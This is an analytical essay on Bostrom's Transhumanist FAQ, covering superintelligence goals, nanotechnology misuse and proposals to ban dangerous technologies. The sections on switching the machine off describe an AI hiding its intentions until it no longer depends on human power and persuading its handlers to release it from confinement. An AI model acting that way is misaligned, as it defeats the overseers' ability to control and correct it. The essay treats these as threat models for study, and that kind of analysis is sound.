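In 2002 Bostrom had been more careful about the result. He feared a world that reflected only the "idiosyncratic values" of the machine's owners or designers, but whether it counted as an existential disaster depended on what those values were. A generous group might share the benefits, and could do so while giving up very little. *Ethical Issues* argues that if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life. If the rulers kept 99.9% of everything and divided the rest, other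 people might be far better off than they are today, but they would still have no say in how the world was run. The FAQ does not settle whether prosperity without power would be enough to avoid an existential disaster.

Working out how to give a machine goals could make this danger worse. A would-be ruler has little to gain from building a superintelligence whose goals its designers cannot control, but designers who can reliably give it any goal can choose obedience to themselves. "Friendliness to humans" rules this out only if it means friendliness to all humans, which Bostrom specifies in the paper but not in the FAQ. He also places the obligation to choose humane goals on the creator, who may have the most to gain from ignoring it.

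### The tallest 90 percent

Most of answer 3.9 is reassuring. Bostrom points out that people in modern societies already have very different abilities, and that laws and institutions stop them from assaulting one another without making them equal. He expects human enhancement to produce a continuum of people, many only slightly different from the unenhanced, instead of two hostile species. The tallest 90% of the population could, in principle, band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%. Bostrom takes the fact that they don't as evidence that a well-organised society can hold together even though many such coalitions are possible.

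The example works because people belong to many overlapping groups, and no group stays together for every purpose. A tall person may have short children, short colleagues and tall enemies. Members of a tall alliance would also have reason to fear one another. If the survivors repeatedly turned on the shortest tenth of those who remained, a person of median height would be among the victims in the seventh round, which would leave about 48% of the original population (0.9⁷). Most members of the alliance are therefore safer under a law that protects everybody.

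This is only limited reassurance, even among humans. Bostrom acknowledges at the start of the answer that people have often united to enslave or massacre others. Good institutions make such violence less likely, but they can fail.

The example of the tallest 90% does not apply to a machine that is more powerful than everyone else combined. Such a machine needs no allies, so nobody can weaken it by leaving the alliance, and it has no later round to fear. Police and courts could not compel it to obey. Bostrom does not extend the example's reassurance to superintelligence. In the last paragraph, he asks what would happen if a single being or a small group could take over the planet, and his remedy changes from strong institutions to humane goals.

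That last paragraph also covers people who make themselves that powerful. A designer might give a new machine a top goal, but people who enhance their own brains start with the ordinary human mix of competing desires, so Bostrom's advice about goal structures is of little use to them.

Which remedy is relevant depends on how many superintelligences there are and how gradually they appear. Several machines of similar power might restrain one another, much as human groups do. But Bostrom notes in *Ethical Issues* that software is easy to copy, and a million copies with the same goal might act as one group. Even rivalry between machines might not protect humans, just as European empires kept one another in check for centuries while taking land from weaker peoples.

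### Whether intelligence brings better morals

One objection to this argument is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to behave well. Yudkowsky held a version of this view in February 1999. He claimed that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, and that he had a formal result proving it. He thought that joy was more likely than pain to be good, and that greater intelligence was more likely to lead to the best future. He asked Bostrom not to burden the initial goals with "forty-seven coercions" or safeguards against changing them.

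On 24 February Bostrom replied that this gave Yudkowsky no reason to oppose giving a superintelligence an initial respect for human rights. The machine would discover any objective morality that existed and change its values accordingly, he argued, and if there was none, people would be glad of the values they had given it. He was willing to let a superintelligence change its goals once it knew precisely what it was doing.

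This is a good practical reply, but Bostrom's permission for the machine to change its fundamental values would probably make no difference, because he believed it would not want to change them. If its makers got human rights slightly wrong, the machine might keep their mistake forever. The remaining disagreement was whether discovering a moral truth would make a machine care about it.

In *Ethical Issues*, Bostrom concedes that a superintelligence could surpass humans at moral reasoning, at least where reasoning can answer moral questions. That doesn't mean it would act on the answers. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might be able to write an excellent book on ethics, and would do so if that helped it make more paperclips.

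### Switching the machine off

Another objection is that people could turn off a dangerous machine. The Extropians argued about this in August 1998, after den Otter claimed that a hostile superintelligence could conquer the world. He said it would think thousands of times faster than humans, and most people would never know what had happened to them. Peter McCluskey (1998), in *Re: 5,000,000 transhumans*, asked whether den Otter really meant that people could not turn off the power to all the world's computers.

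McCluskey did not believe the first AI would suddenly leap ahead. He expected its software to be less efficient than the human brain, which had evolved over millions of years, so some of its thinking might be quite slow. He also expected it to have limited control over anything outside computers, and thought people would have time to create a variety of AIs before any of them controlled powerful tools. When den Otter described the machine leaving the planet and surrounding itself with weapons, McCluskey asked whether it could do this as soon as someone created it.

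His questions expose a weakness in the argument about power, since a new machine cannot use technologies it has not yet built. But to stop it, people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to act. Switching off every computer would be a disaster for hospitals, banks and food supplies, so governments would hesitate unless the evidence was very strong. A machine that could plan might avoid giving them that evidence until it no longer depended on their power stations.

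Bostrom replied in 2003 that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only through text, might persuade its handlers to release it. He cites "preliminary experimental evidence" from Yudkowsky, who had played a confined AI in online conversations and persuaded the other players to let him out. Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts. The games show that some people can change their minds under pressure from another human, but players with nothing real at stake may give in more easily than guards responsible for a dangerous machine.

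Yudkowsky thought the dispute was partly about which assumptions are cautious. A cautious forecaster might expect slow progress and assume that someone could always switch the machine off, but a cautious designer should prepare for rapid progress and assume that nobody could. He compared this with building a toll bridge, where investors should assume half the expected traffic and engineers should assume ten times the expected traffic. On this view, designers should welcome the possibility of switching a machine off but not depend on it.

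In 1999 Bostrom thought that confinement and close monitoring were adequate for AIs of roughly human ability, and that the potential danger arose only with "seriously superhuman" minds. People would then have to judge when a machine had passed from one level to the other, which could happen within days.

### What friendliness means

Bostrom does not define friendliness in the FAQ, although he wants it to be the machine's top goal. The omission matters because people disagree about what is good for them. Yudkowsky expected twenty futurists to give twenty different accounts of what a friendly AI would do. His own quick summary was eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant it for humans, who could fill in the gaps, not as an instruction for an early AI.

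He argued that some of the disagreement was about facts. In his example, Dexters and Sinisters on an imaginary planet fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want to prevent accidents, so a friendly traffic controller could find out which side was safer and use it. This approach does not help when people want different things, as they do in many disputes about religion or the treatment of animals.

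For the remaining cases, Yudkowsky provisionally adopted "volition-based Friendliness". Under this principle, the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to prevent them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. People could live if they wanted to, and could probably die if they wanted to. He knew that "involuntary" raised further problems. When he quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* that forbids interfering with a self-aware citizen without consent, he inserted "defined how?" after both "self-aware" and "consent".

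Bostrom left the definition of benevolence open in his 2003 paper. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should receive a significant share of the machine's help. He also suggested asking the superintelligence how people would judge the possible outcomes if they were more intelligent and had thought for a very long time. Its makers might then not need to write a complete moral theory, but they would still have to build a machine with the goal of finding the true answer and reporting it honestly.

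A poor definition of friendliness could fail less obviously than a goal of making paperclips. Bostrom feared a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. For example, a machine that measured friendliness by reported happiness might drug everyone.

### From a sentence to a goal

Even a good definition has no effect until a machine adopts it as a goal. Brown raised this problem in February 1999. An AI told that harming humans is wrong might extend the rule to all sentient life, then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If its instructions also allowed force to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows.

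Bostrom answered that the makers could avoid such results by giving the machine a desire to interpret its values as they had intended. He even thought the problem became easier with a superintelligence, because people could state its values in human language. Brown replied that a set of moral principles does not uniquely determine what anyone will decide.

Brown's reply identifies a problem of interpretation, which a superintelligence might be good at solving. The harder problem is giving the machine the goal of interpreting instructions correctly. Stating that goal in English is not enough, because a superintelligence could understand the sentence perfectly and still pursue a different goal.

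In 2001, Yudkowsky divided the work of building a friendly AI into three problems: getting it to make the right decisions (Friendship content), enabling it to learn what friendliness requires (acquisition), and making it want to learn this (structure). He thought only the structural problem was unique to friendly AI, and he dismissed "endless lists of proscriptions". He also thought programmers were almost certain to make errors, so the structure had to lead the AI to correct them.

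Two of the FAQ's answers are hard to combine, and it does not address the difficulty. In his answer on superintelligence, Bostrom considers a machine that learns from experience like an infant, but in answer 3.9 he recommends a clear goal structure with one goal at the top. A machine that learns might have no such structure, or no place where anyone could write the goal. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are machines that learn, and later researchers have studied how the goals a system acquires differ from those its developers intend.

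Yudkowsky moved away from parts of his 2001 proposal soon after the FAQ appeared. In 2004 he suggested that a friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This gave less weight to what people actually ask for, since someone may ask for the first of two boxes because they believe it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in the second. In autobiographical essays in 2008, he described his 2001 thinking as a rearguard action in defence of his earlier beliefs, including the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right. He had kept repairing his plans without admitting that he had been wrong.

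## Misuse of molecular nanotechnology

The Transhumanist FAQ lists destructive uses of nanotechnology first among its grave risks, ahead of engineered disease and artificial intelligence. Bostrom means molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way to manufacture objects by controlling exactly where each atom goes. It depends on a machine called an assembler, which nobody has built.

### The assembler

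As Bostrom describes it, an assembler would have one or more computer-controlled robotic arms, too small to see under a microscope. An arm would hold a reactive molecule against an unfinished object at the exact place where the two should bond. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random, but an assembler would control which ones met and where. By repeating this step, an advanced assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler.

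Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which takes up only a few thousand cubic nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). It links amino acids one by one in the order that a strand of messenger RNA specifies, and the finished chain folds into a protein. Bostrom expects nanotechnology to extend this ability to materials unlike anything in nature.

The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow instructions to build things. It is weaker evidence for a machine that could build almost anything, because a ribosome makes only one type of chain. It also can't copy itself without the rest of the cell.

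Self-copying matters because a single assembler would take far too long to make anything large. If it first made billions of copies of itself, they could work together on objects as big as space vehicles. Bostrom thinks the products might cost about as much as firewood, hay or potatoes, which also come from molecular machinery that reproduces itself. Most of the necessary atoms are common in dirt, so the valuable part of a product would be its design.

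Weapons would be cheap for the same reasons. Anyone with one assembler, a design and some dirt could make as many as they liked.

### Thirty-six doublings

The standard illustration comes from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes at length. Drexler estimates that a replicator, with its arms, computer and instruction tape, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumes a billion to leave a margin. An arm that places a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

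One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and ten hours is enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

If they were mostly carbon, 69 billion replicators would weigh only about a milligram. Starting from a single replicator, the total would weigh more than a tonne after 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours, and more than all life on Earth after 108 doublings, or 30 hours.

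Drexler imagined his replicators in a bottle of chemicals, where they would stop when they ran out of ingredients. Outside the bottle, they would have to find energy and materials, spread to new places and get rid of waste heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out how much this would slow them down. He uses "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of the biosphere by machines that turn it into copies of themselves.

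He considers living things the most likely target because they contain both carbon and chemical energy, while rock has little of either. A replicator might still have to wait for scarce elements, and the sulphur in some existing designs could make each copy take up to 41 times longer. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

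The heat from replication is harder to avoid, and it could reveal the replicators. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which he considers near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. In the final stage they would give off about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 6% of the power the Earth receives from the sun. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to notice.

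This is much better than 30 hours, but heat would not slow the early stages. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds begin to slow down only when they together weigh about 50 million tonnes. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, they could reach that weight in about two hours. Defenders would have months to act, but they would face an enormous number of machines.

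Freitas also considers "gray dust", airborne replicators that live on sunlight and the gases in the air. They could block out the sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them at 1% of full coverage, about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Dust monitors might find them much earlier, and the replicators' growth would slow once they began to shade one another. Freitas proposes cleaning the air with a worldwide net carried by tiny robots that cannot copy themselves. He concludes that early detection is possible in every case he examined, but three and a half hours would be early enough only if these robots were already in place.

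### Accident, attack and arms race

Bostrom begins with "gray goo", the accidental release of a replicator that destroys the biosphere. Predators, diseases and competition for food keep ordinary organisms in check, but he sees no reason they would stop a machine made of unfamiliar materials. However, he thinks simple engineering safeguards could make such an accident almost arbitrarily improbable.

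In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that engineers could, for example, avoid self-replication, keep the machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. Freitas agrees that an accident is very unlikely, because a machine able to digest many kinds of living matter would be extremely difficult to design, and engineers would have to do so deliberately.

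Safeguards do not stop people who want to cause the disaster. Bostrom fears that a terrorist group or "even a lone psychopath" could destroy life on Earth if nobody had prepared a defence. The replicators might eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block its sunlight. In 2002 he ranked deliberate misuse first and accidental release sixth.

This is partly because nanotechnology would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. A state that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain rare materials and build large plants, which inspectors can look for. Nanotechnology would need neither, and many parts of a destructive machine would also have peaceful uses.

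Freitas adds that attackers could let their machines multiply quietly, then order them all to start destroying. While the machines multiply, defenders have some advantages because they can prepare their own machines beforehand, those machines do not have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the preparation still helps fully. In his example, about 40 grams of robots inside a person's body could kill in one second, while a milligram would take about 60 years, so defense depends on finding the robots while there are few of them.

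Bostrom's other concern is an arms race between states. He cites the physicist Mark Gubrud's argument that nanotechnology would create more "arms race instability" than nuclear weapons did, because each state would have a compelling reason to keep building weapons. Gubrud also argues that it would create more "crisis instability", because each state would have a compelling reason to strike first.

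Exponential production could give both sides in an arms race a reason to attack first. Suppose two rival states can each double their weapons factories every four hours. If one starts a day earlier, it will be six doublings ahead, with 64 times as many factories, and will keep that ratio for as long as both continue to double. The leader may want to attack in case its own growth hits limits first and its rival catches up, while the rival may want to attack before it falls hopelessly behind. Real factories would need energy, materials and tested designs, so the lead would probably be smaller.

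The argument also depends on whether a state could retaliate after an attack. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that an enemy cannot win by striking first, and states with nanotechnology might find an equivalent. Bostrom does not discuss this possibility. He points out that predicting an arms race is not enough to prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race.

An arms race can also make accidents more likely, so the two dangers are less separate than the FAQ implies. In 2002 Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear power, which engineers could in principle have used only in peaceful reactors. Governments also built bombs and put them on high alert, which created a risk of accidental war. A state may even deliberately make its weapons risky so that its enemies fear it might lose control of them.

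A May 2000 mailing-list message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, adds that replicators would arrive late in such a conflict. Its writer expected the first important "nanoweapons" to be jet fighters made of diamond-like materials, followed by huge numbers of nuclear weapons. States would have to survive those before anyone could release gray dust. The writer concluded that even if Freitas was right in every detail, he had not shown a safe path to nanotechnology.

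### The window of vulnerability

Bostrom connects these dangers with an argument about timing:

1. Someone with an assembler could build a replicator that destroys living things. It would have to succeed only once.
2. A defence would have to find and disable such replicators wherever they appeared. Bostrom imagines a "global immune system" made of nanomachines.
3. The defence may be harder to build than the replicator, and may therefore arrive later.
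4. Until it arrives, anyone able to make the replicator could cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop.
5. People must therefore keep assemblers out of the wrong hands during this period.

In 2002 Bostrom thought a replicator would be "considerably easier" to develop than a defence against it, which made a dangerous period likely. In the FAQ he says only that the defence "could" be more difficult and that this "could" open a window of vulnerability. The weaker claim is easier to justify and still gives people a reason to prepare.

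The danger depends on how long the window lasts and how many people have assemblers. Suppose each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a destructive replicator. With ten owners, the chance of a release within ten years is about 1%. With a thousand equally trustworthy owners, it is about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why Bostrom worries so much about proliferation.

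The weakest step in the argument is the comparison between replicator and defence. A destructive replicator would have to survive outdoors, find energy and digest many different materials, and Freitas does not expect it to be easy to build. The first laboratory to make an assembler might also have several years before anyone else caught up. Terrorists would then have a chance to attack before a defence existed only if building the defence took longer than that head start.

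But a defence also has to be in place everywhere. Freitas estimates that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ tiny robots, which would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use ten gigawatts of power. Persuading every government to let another country's robots into its citizens' bodies would be much harder than meeting these physical requirements.

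Freitas and Merkle think effective countermeasures should be feasible but will take significant effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected that a defensive shield would itself be terribly dangerous. It might malfunction and attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body. Whoever controlled it could also use it as a weapon.

Bostrom assumes that the window eventually closes, although in his 1998 essay he left open whether an adequate defence was possible. He suggests developing superintelligence first as one way to shorten the window, but this would replace the danger from nanotechnology with the danger from superintelligence.

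### Whether assemblers are possible

In the FAQ, Bostrom writes that Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* showed assemblers to be consistent with the laws of chemistry. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, disagreed. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and that there was no room for that many fingers. He added that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would often bond to the machine and not come off.

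Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do, without holding each atom separately. The FAQ's description is consistent with this, since its assembler grabs a molecule but "not necessarily individual atoms".

Their final exchange appeared in December 2003, two months after the date on the FAQ. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Without water, he thought, pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes, using mechanical positioning to guide the reactions.

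Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Experimenters had already used the tip of a scanning microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom on a cold surface, so positioning molecules can at least sometimes produce a chosen reaction. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was harder to answer. A general assembler would need a large set of reliable reactions, and a few successes do not show that such a set exists. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such manufacturing systems' speed, error rates or range of reactions.

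Drexler never claimed that an assembler could build everything. As Freitas and Merkle point out, his 1986 book says that assemblers could not build some things that could exist. Bostrom also limits the claim to "almost any" structure, but his claim that Drexler had settled the chemistry was too strong.

### Factories instead of free replicators

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on safe manufacturing with molecular machines. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the paper, Drexler no longer thought large-scale molecular manufacturing needed self-replicating machines, and he believed it could be inherently safe.

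The alternative is a factory whose machines are fixed in place and don't have to find their own raw materials. Small machines join molecules into blocks, larger machines join the blocks into parts, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's example of a car made from a thousand pieces, each made from a thousand smaller pieces. Ten such levels are more than enough, because 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰ and even a large car contains fewer than 10²⁹ atoms.

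A factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially and remain cheap. This undermines the FAQ's claim that low costs depend on assemblers copying themselves. It also makes accidental gray goo even less plausible, but does little to reduce the other dangers. Someone could deliberately use a factory to make destructive replicators, and a government could use one to make ordinary weapons in enormous quantities. Phoenix and Drexler considered such weapons a more serious concern than gray goo.

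### The 2018 guess

Bostrom reported that people who knew the field commonly expected the first assembler around 2018, give or take a decade, although some thought it might take much longer. In a 2001 interview with Nanotechnology Now, he said that nanotechnology had been moving a little faster than he expected.

By October 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated anything close to a general assembler. The range runs until 2028, but success by then looks very unlikely. Researchers have become much better at designing proteins, part of one of the routes Bostrom described. They have also moved single atoms with microscopes, built a mechanical arm out of DNA, and made a small artificial molecule that links a few amino acids in order, far more slowly than a ribosome. None of these machines can build a wide range of materials or copy itself.

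The missed date is only moderate evidence that assemblers are impossible. Bostrom noted that the US government spent more than $600 million on nanotechnology in 2002, but that little of it went towards assemblers. Drexler later blamed slow progress partly on this neglect. But companies have had more than twenty years to pursue a technology that would be very profitable, and few have tried, perhaps because the first steps are so difficult.

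If assemblers are never built, gray goo and the nanotechnology arms race cannot happen as Bostrom described them. The argument about timing still applies to biology, where self-copying machines already exist. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* makes the comparison with bacteria and reports that some biologists believed they were close to creating a microbe in the laboratory. In 2010, researchers put a synthetic genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided.

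The closest modern equivalent of gray goo may be "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape immune systems and predators and spread widely. Bostrom had feared replicators for the same reason, that nature's usual checks might not work on something with an unfamiliar chemistry. The scientists thought that making mirror bacteria would take at least a decade, and recommended against trying.

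Without assemblers, one of the main dangers behind Bostrom's 20% estimate also disappears, so the estimate should be lower unless other dangers have grown to replace it.

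## Whether dangerous technologies should be banned or regulated

The scientists who warned about mirror life wanted their colleagues not to create one kind of organism. Bill Joy had made a much broader proposal in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that humanity should give up the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, a policy he called relinquishment. Bostrom answers him in question 3.4 of the FAQ, where he rejects a general ban and recommends influencing which technologies arrive first.

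### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy saw two main differences between these technologies and the weapons of the twentieth century. A bomb explodes only once, but the products of the new technologies might copy themselves. Using the new technologies might also require only knowledge, whereas few groups except governments could run a nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programme. Joy feared that individuals would soon be capable of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

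Joy also worried about intelligent machines, partly because of a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. He condemned the murders but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski imagined that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society might become so complicated that nobody could run it without them, and switching them off would amount to suicide. This could happen without a hostile superintelligence. Giving a superintelligence friendly goals, as Bostrom advised, would not prevent it if the dependence grew out of many ordinary machines that each did what their owners wanted.

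Relinquishment was the only realistic way to survive that Joy could see. Some people hoped to spread into space before disaster struck, but he asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and suspected the danger would follow the colonists. He did not expect defensive shields to be ready in time, and thought developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

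His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without first demanding that other countries do the same. The weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so a country that developed them would endanger itself. The same reasoning applies to any weapon that is hard to invent and easy to copy. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

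The history after 1972 is less encouraging than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no routine inspections that might have exposed the programme. Still, American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, and the convention left the United States free to develop vaccines. A country can give up a weapon and keep working on defences against it, at least where researchers can separate the two.

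Joy accepted that checking compliance would be hard. It is harder the more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and these technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. Inspectors would have to search computer networks as well as laboratories, companies would need new protection for their intellectual property, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

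Bostrom overstates Joy's position when he describes him as wanting research in all three fields to stop. Joy wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" and of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). But he did not say exactly which technologies he meant, and a ban on part of a field is hard to judge until someone specifies what it covers.

### Four replies to a ban

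Bostrom reports four replies that other people had made to Joy:

- There is no realistic prospect of a worldwide ban.
- The technologies have enormous potential benefits that people would not want to lose.
- The poorest people may tolerate more risk in developments that could improve their lives.
- A ban may increase the danger, because it would delay defences and weaken those who obeyed it relative to less scrupulous groups.

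He does not say which of these would still apply if governments could verify and enforce a ban, a possibility he leaves open. His advice on military technologies applies "unless they can be verifiably banned", and he notes that better surveillance or changes in the international system could make a ban enforceable later.

Verification would weaken the first reply. It would remove one of the best reasons governments have for refusing a ban, the fear that others will cheat, though it would not make governments want one.

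It would also reduce the advantage of cheating. Suppose a secret weapons programme takes five years. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each year, it has a 33% chance of finishing undetected (0.8⁵). If they have a 70% chance each year, that falls to about 0.2%. If inspectors do find the programme, other states must still be willing to stop the violator, which may be difficult if it already has nuclear weapons.

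The argument that a ban would deprive people of a technology's benefits is strongest when the ban is well enforced, because people then lose those benefits. How much they lose depends on the scope of the ban. Medicine would lose little if governments banned only work on turning viruses into weapons, but a great deal if they banned genetic engineering.

The argument about the poor is weaker, because nobody can accept a risk of extinction for themselves alone. Someone without clean water or basic medicine might reasonably gamble on a technology that a wealthy person would avoid, but they would be risking everyone else's life too. Bostrom also expects that universal access to life-extending technologies will probably come later than the technologies themselves, so the poorest would share the danger immediately but the benefits only later. This is a good reason to give them a say in the decision,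 but it does not show what the decision should be.

A perfect ban on destructive replicators would remove the need for a defence against them. Delaying defensive research would still be harmful if the same research protected people from other threats, such as natural epidemics, or if the ban later failed.

### The Extropy Institute's answer

The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) was an earlier and angrier response to Joy. It calls relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", arguing that six billion people would never agree to it and that a partial ban would disarm responsible people while leaving the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". The essay recommends that open societies develop the technologies faster, along with protection against them.

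The essay allows for some restraint, such as building safeguards into nanomachines. Kurzweil had recommended this kind of "fine-grained relinquishment". But less careful developers would refuse even that, so the essay treats such restraint as an addition to rapid progress rather than a substitute for it.

The essay argues that people should avert the danger from AI by merging with the machines, through implants and economic ties, so that the two never become rivals. This assumes that people can merge with machines about as fast as the machines improve. If an independent AI became superintelligent within days, surgery and new business arrangements would be far too slow. The essay also dismisses genetic engineering as an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, whereas Bostrom places engineered disease among the gravest risks.

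Their most basic disagreement is about survival. According to the essay, relinquishment would not necessarily be the most ethical choice even if it made humanity more likely to survive, because survival alone is "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Bostrom also wants more than survival, and would count a permanent failure to develop as an existential disaster. But extinction would end all chance of progress, so he has a stronger reason to accept delay when it makes eventual success more likely.

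A surviving copy of the institute's own FAQ lists a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence but has no answer to it. The answer on politics states a general preference for markets over central government control, but adds that some extropians may support regulations they consider necessary for an open society.

### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom's alternative to a ban is differential technological development, which means trying to slow harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones.

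Suppose a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is twelve, which leaves everyone vulnerable for two years. If extra funding made work on the defence a third faster, it would be ready in nine years. Rules that delayed the weapon by three years would also close the gap. A permanent ban is an extreme form of delay, so Joy and Bostrom partly agree about slowing dangerous work. They disagree about whether defences are safe to build. If Joy is right that defences are as dangerous as the weapons, developing them first does not help.

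Bostrom wants nanotechnology defences in place before offensive capabilities become available to "many independent powers". A few powers could still have dangerous weapons before a defence existed. He focuses on preventing their spread because once many groups have a technology, it is extremely hard to stop others from getting it.

The idea works best in biology. Bostrom recommends promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Masks and sensors are of little use to an attacker, but vaccines are less purely defensive because an attacker could use them to protect their own side. Research into how a virus causes disease may also show how to make the virus more harmful.

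Bostrom expects AI to pose a serious risk only when machines approach or surpass human abilities. At that point, he says, people should promote friendly AI and prevent systems that are unfriendly or unreliable. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took only days, as he says elsewhere it might, that would be too late, and research on friendly goals would have to begin much earlier.

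AI safety research can also speed up AI development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. In this method, people compare a system's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer. It also made chatbots far more useful, which attracted money to the whole field. A funder would have found it hard to support the safety benefits without also speeding up AI.

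Bostrom's most questionable advice is that when a ban on a military technology can't be verified, "countries we regard as responsible" should develop it faster than potential enemies do. The FAQ had readers around the world, who would have regarded different countries as responsible. If people in two rival states followed the advice, each group would urge its own side to go faster, which would produce the kind of arms race Bostrom feared.

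The idea later spread beyond transhumanism. In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and several colleagues proposed it as a general principle for research policy. Their version included substitutes that offer similar benefits to a dangerous technology with less risk. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised. He wanted faster progress on technologies like vaccines, air filtering and secure software, partly because he distrusted the powerful central authority that strict control of dangerous technologies might require.

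### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom thinks superintelligence is especially worth promoting because it could reduce many other risks. It could advise people on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the window of vulnerability. If every step took a tenth of the time, a two-year window would last about ten weeks. He concludes that, if people have a choice, superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, since it could make nanotechnology safer "but not vice versa".

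The following figures are invented to illustrate the argument. The chance of survival is the chance of getting through one transition multiplied by the chance of getting through the other.

| Order | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from AI | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| Superintelligence first, then helps with nanotechnology | 5% | 30% | 66.5% |
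| Nanotechnology first, while researchers use the extra time to halve the AI risk | 20% | 15% | 68% |
| Nanotechnology first, but faster computers increase the AI risk | 20% | 40% | 48% |

Bostrom's argument compares the first two rows. It is correct if the risk from AI is the same whenever AI arrives. But the third row shows that developing nanotechnology first could be the better order, even if nanotechnology itself doesn't make AI safer, if people used the delay to reduce the risk from AI. With these figures, they would have to reduce it to below about 17%.

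They might not get the delay. Joy expected molecular electronics to help produce, by about 2030, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Such computers could make superintelligence easier to build before anyone knew how to control it, as in the last row. Bostrom's conclusion may therefore be right, but his reason is incomplete.

AI has advanced rapidly while nobody has built a molecular assembler, so superintelligence now looks set to come first regardless of the argument for developing it first. That argument might still apply to biotechnology, but it would have to account for AI systems less capable than a superintelligence, which could help an attacker design a disease before any superintelligence was available to help with the defence.

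### Regulation and the duty to justify a launch

Bostrom rejects a blanket ban but allows for regulation. He recommends that scientists review planned high-energy physics experiments in case one could cause a disaster. He also lists surveillance among the technologies that are broadly useful for reducing risk, because it can make "enforcement of necessary regulation more feasible". He sees a strong initial case for pursuing these technologies "as vigorously as possible".

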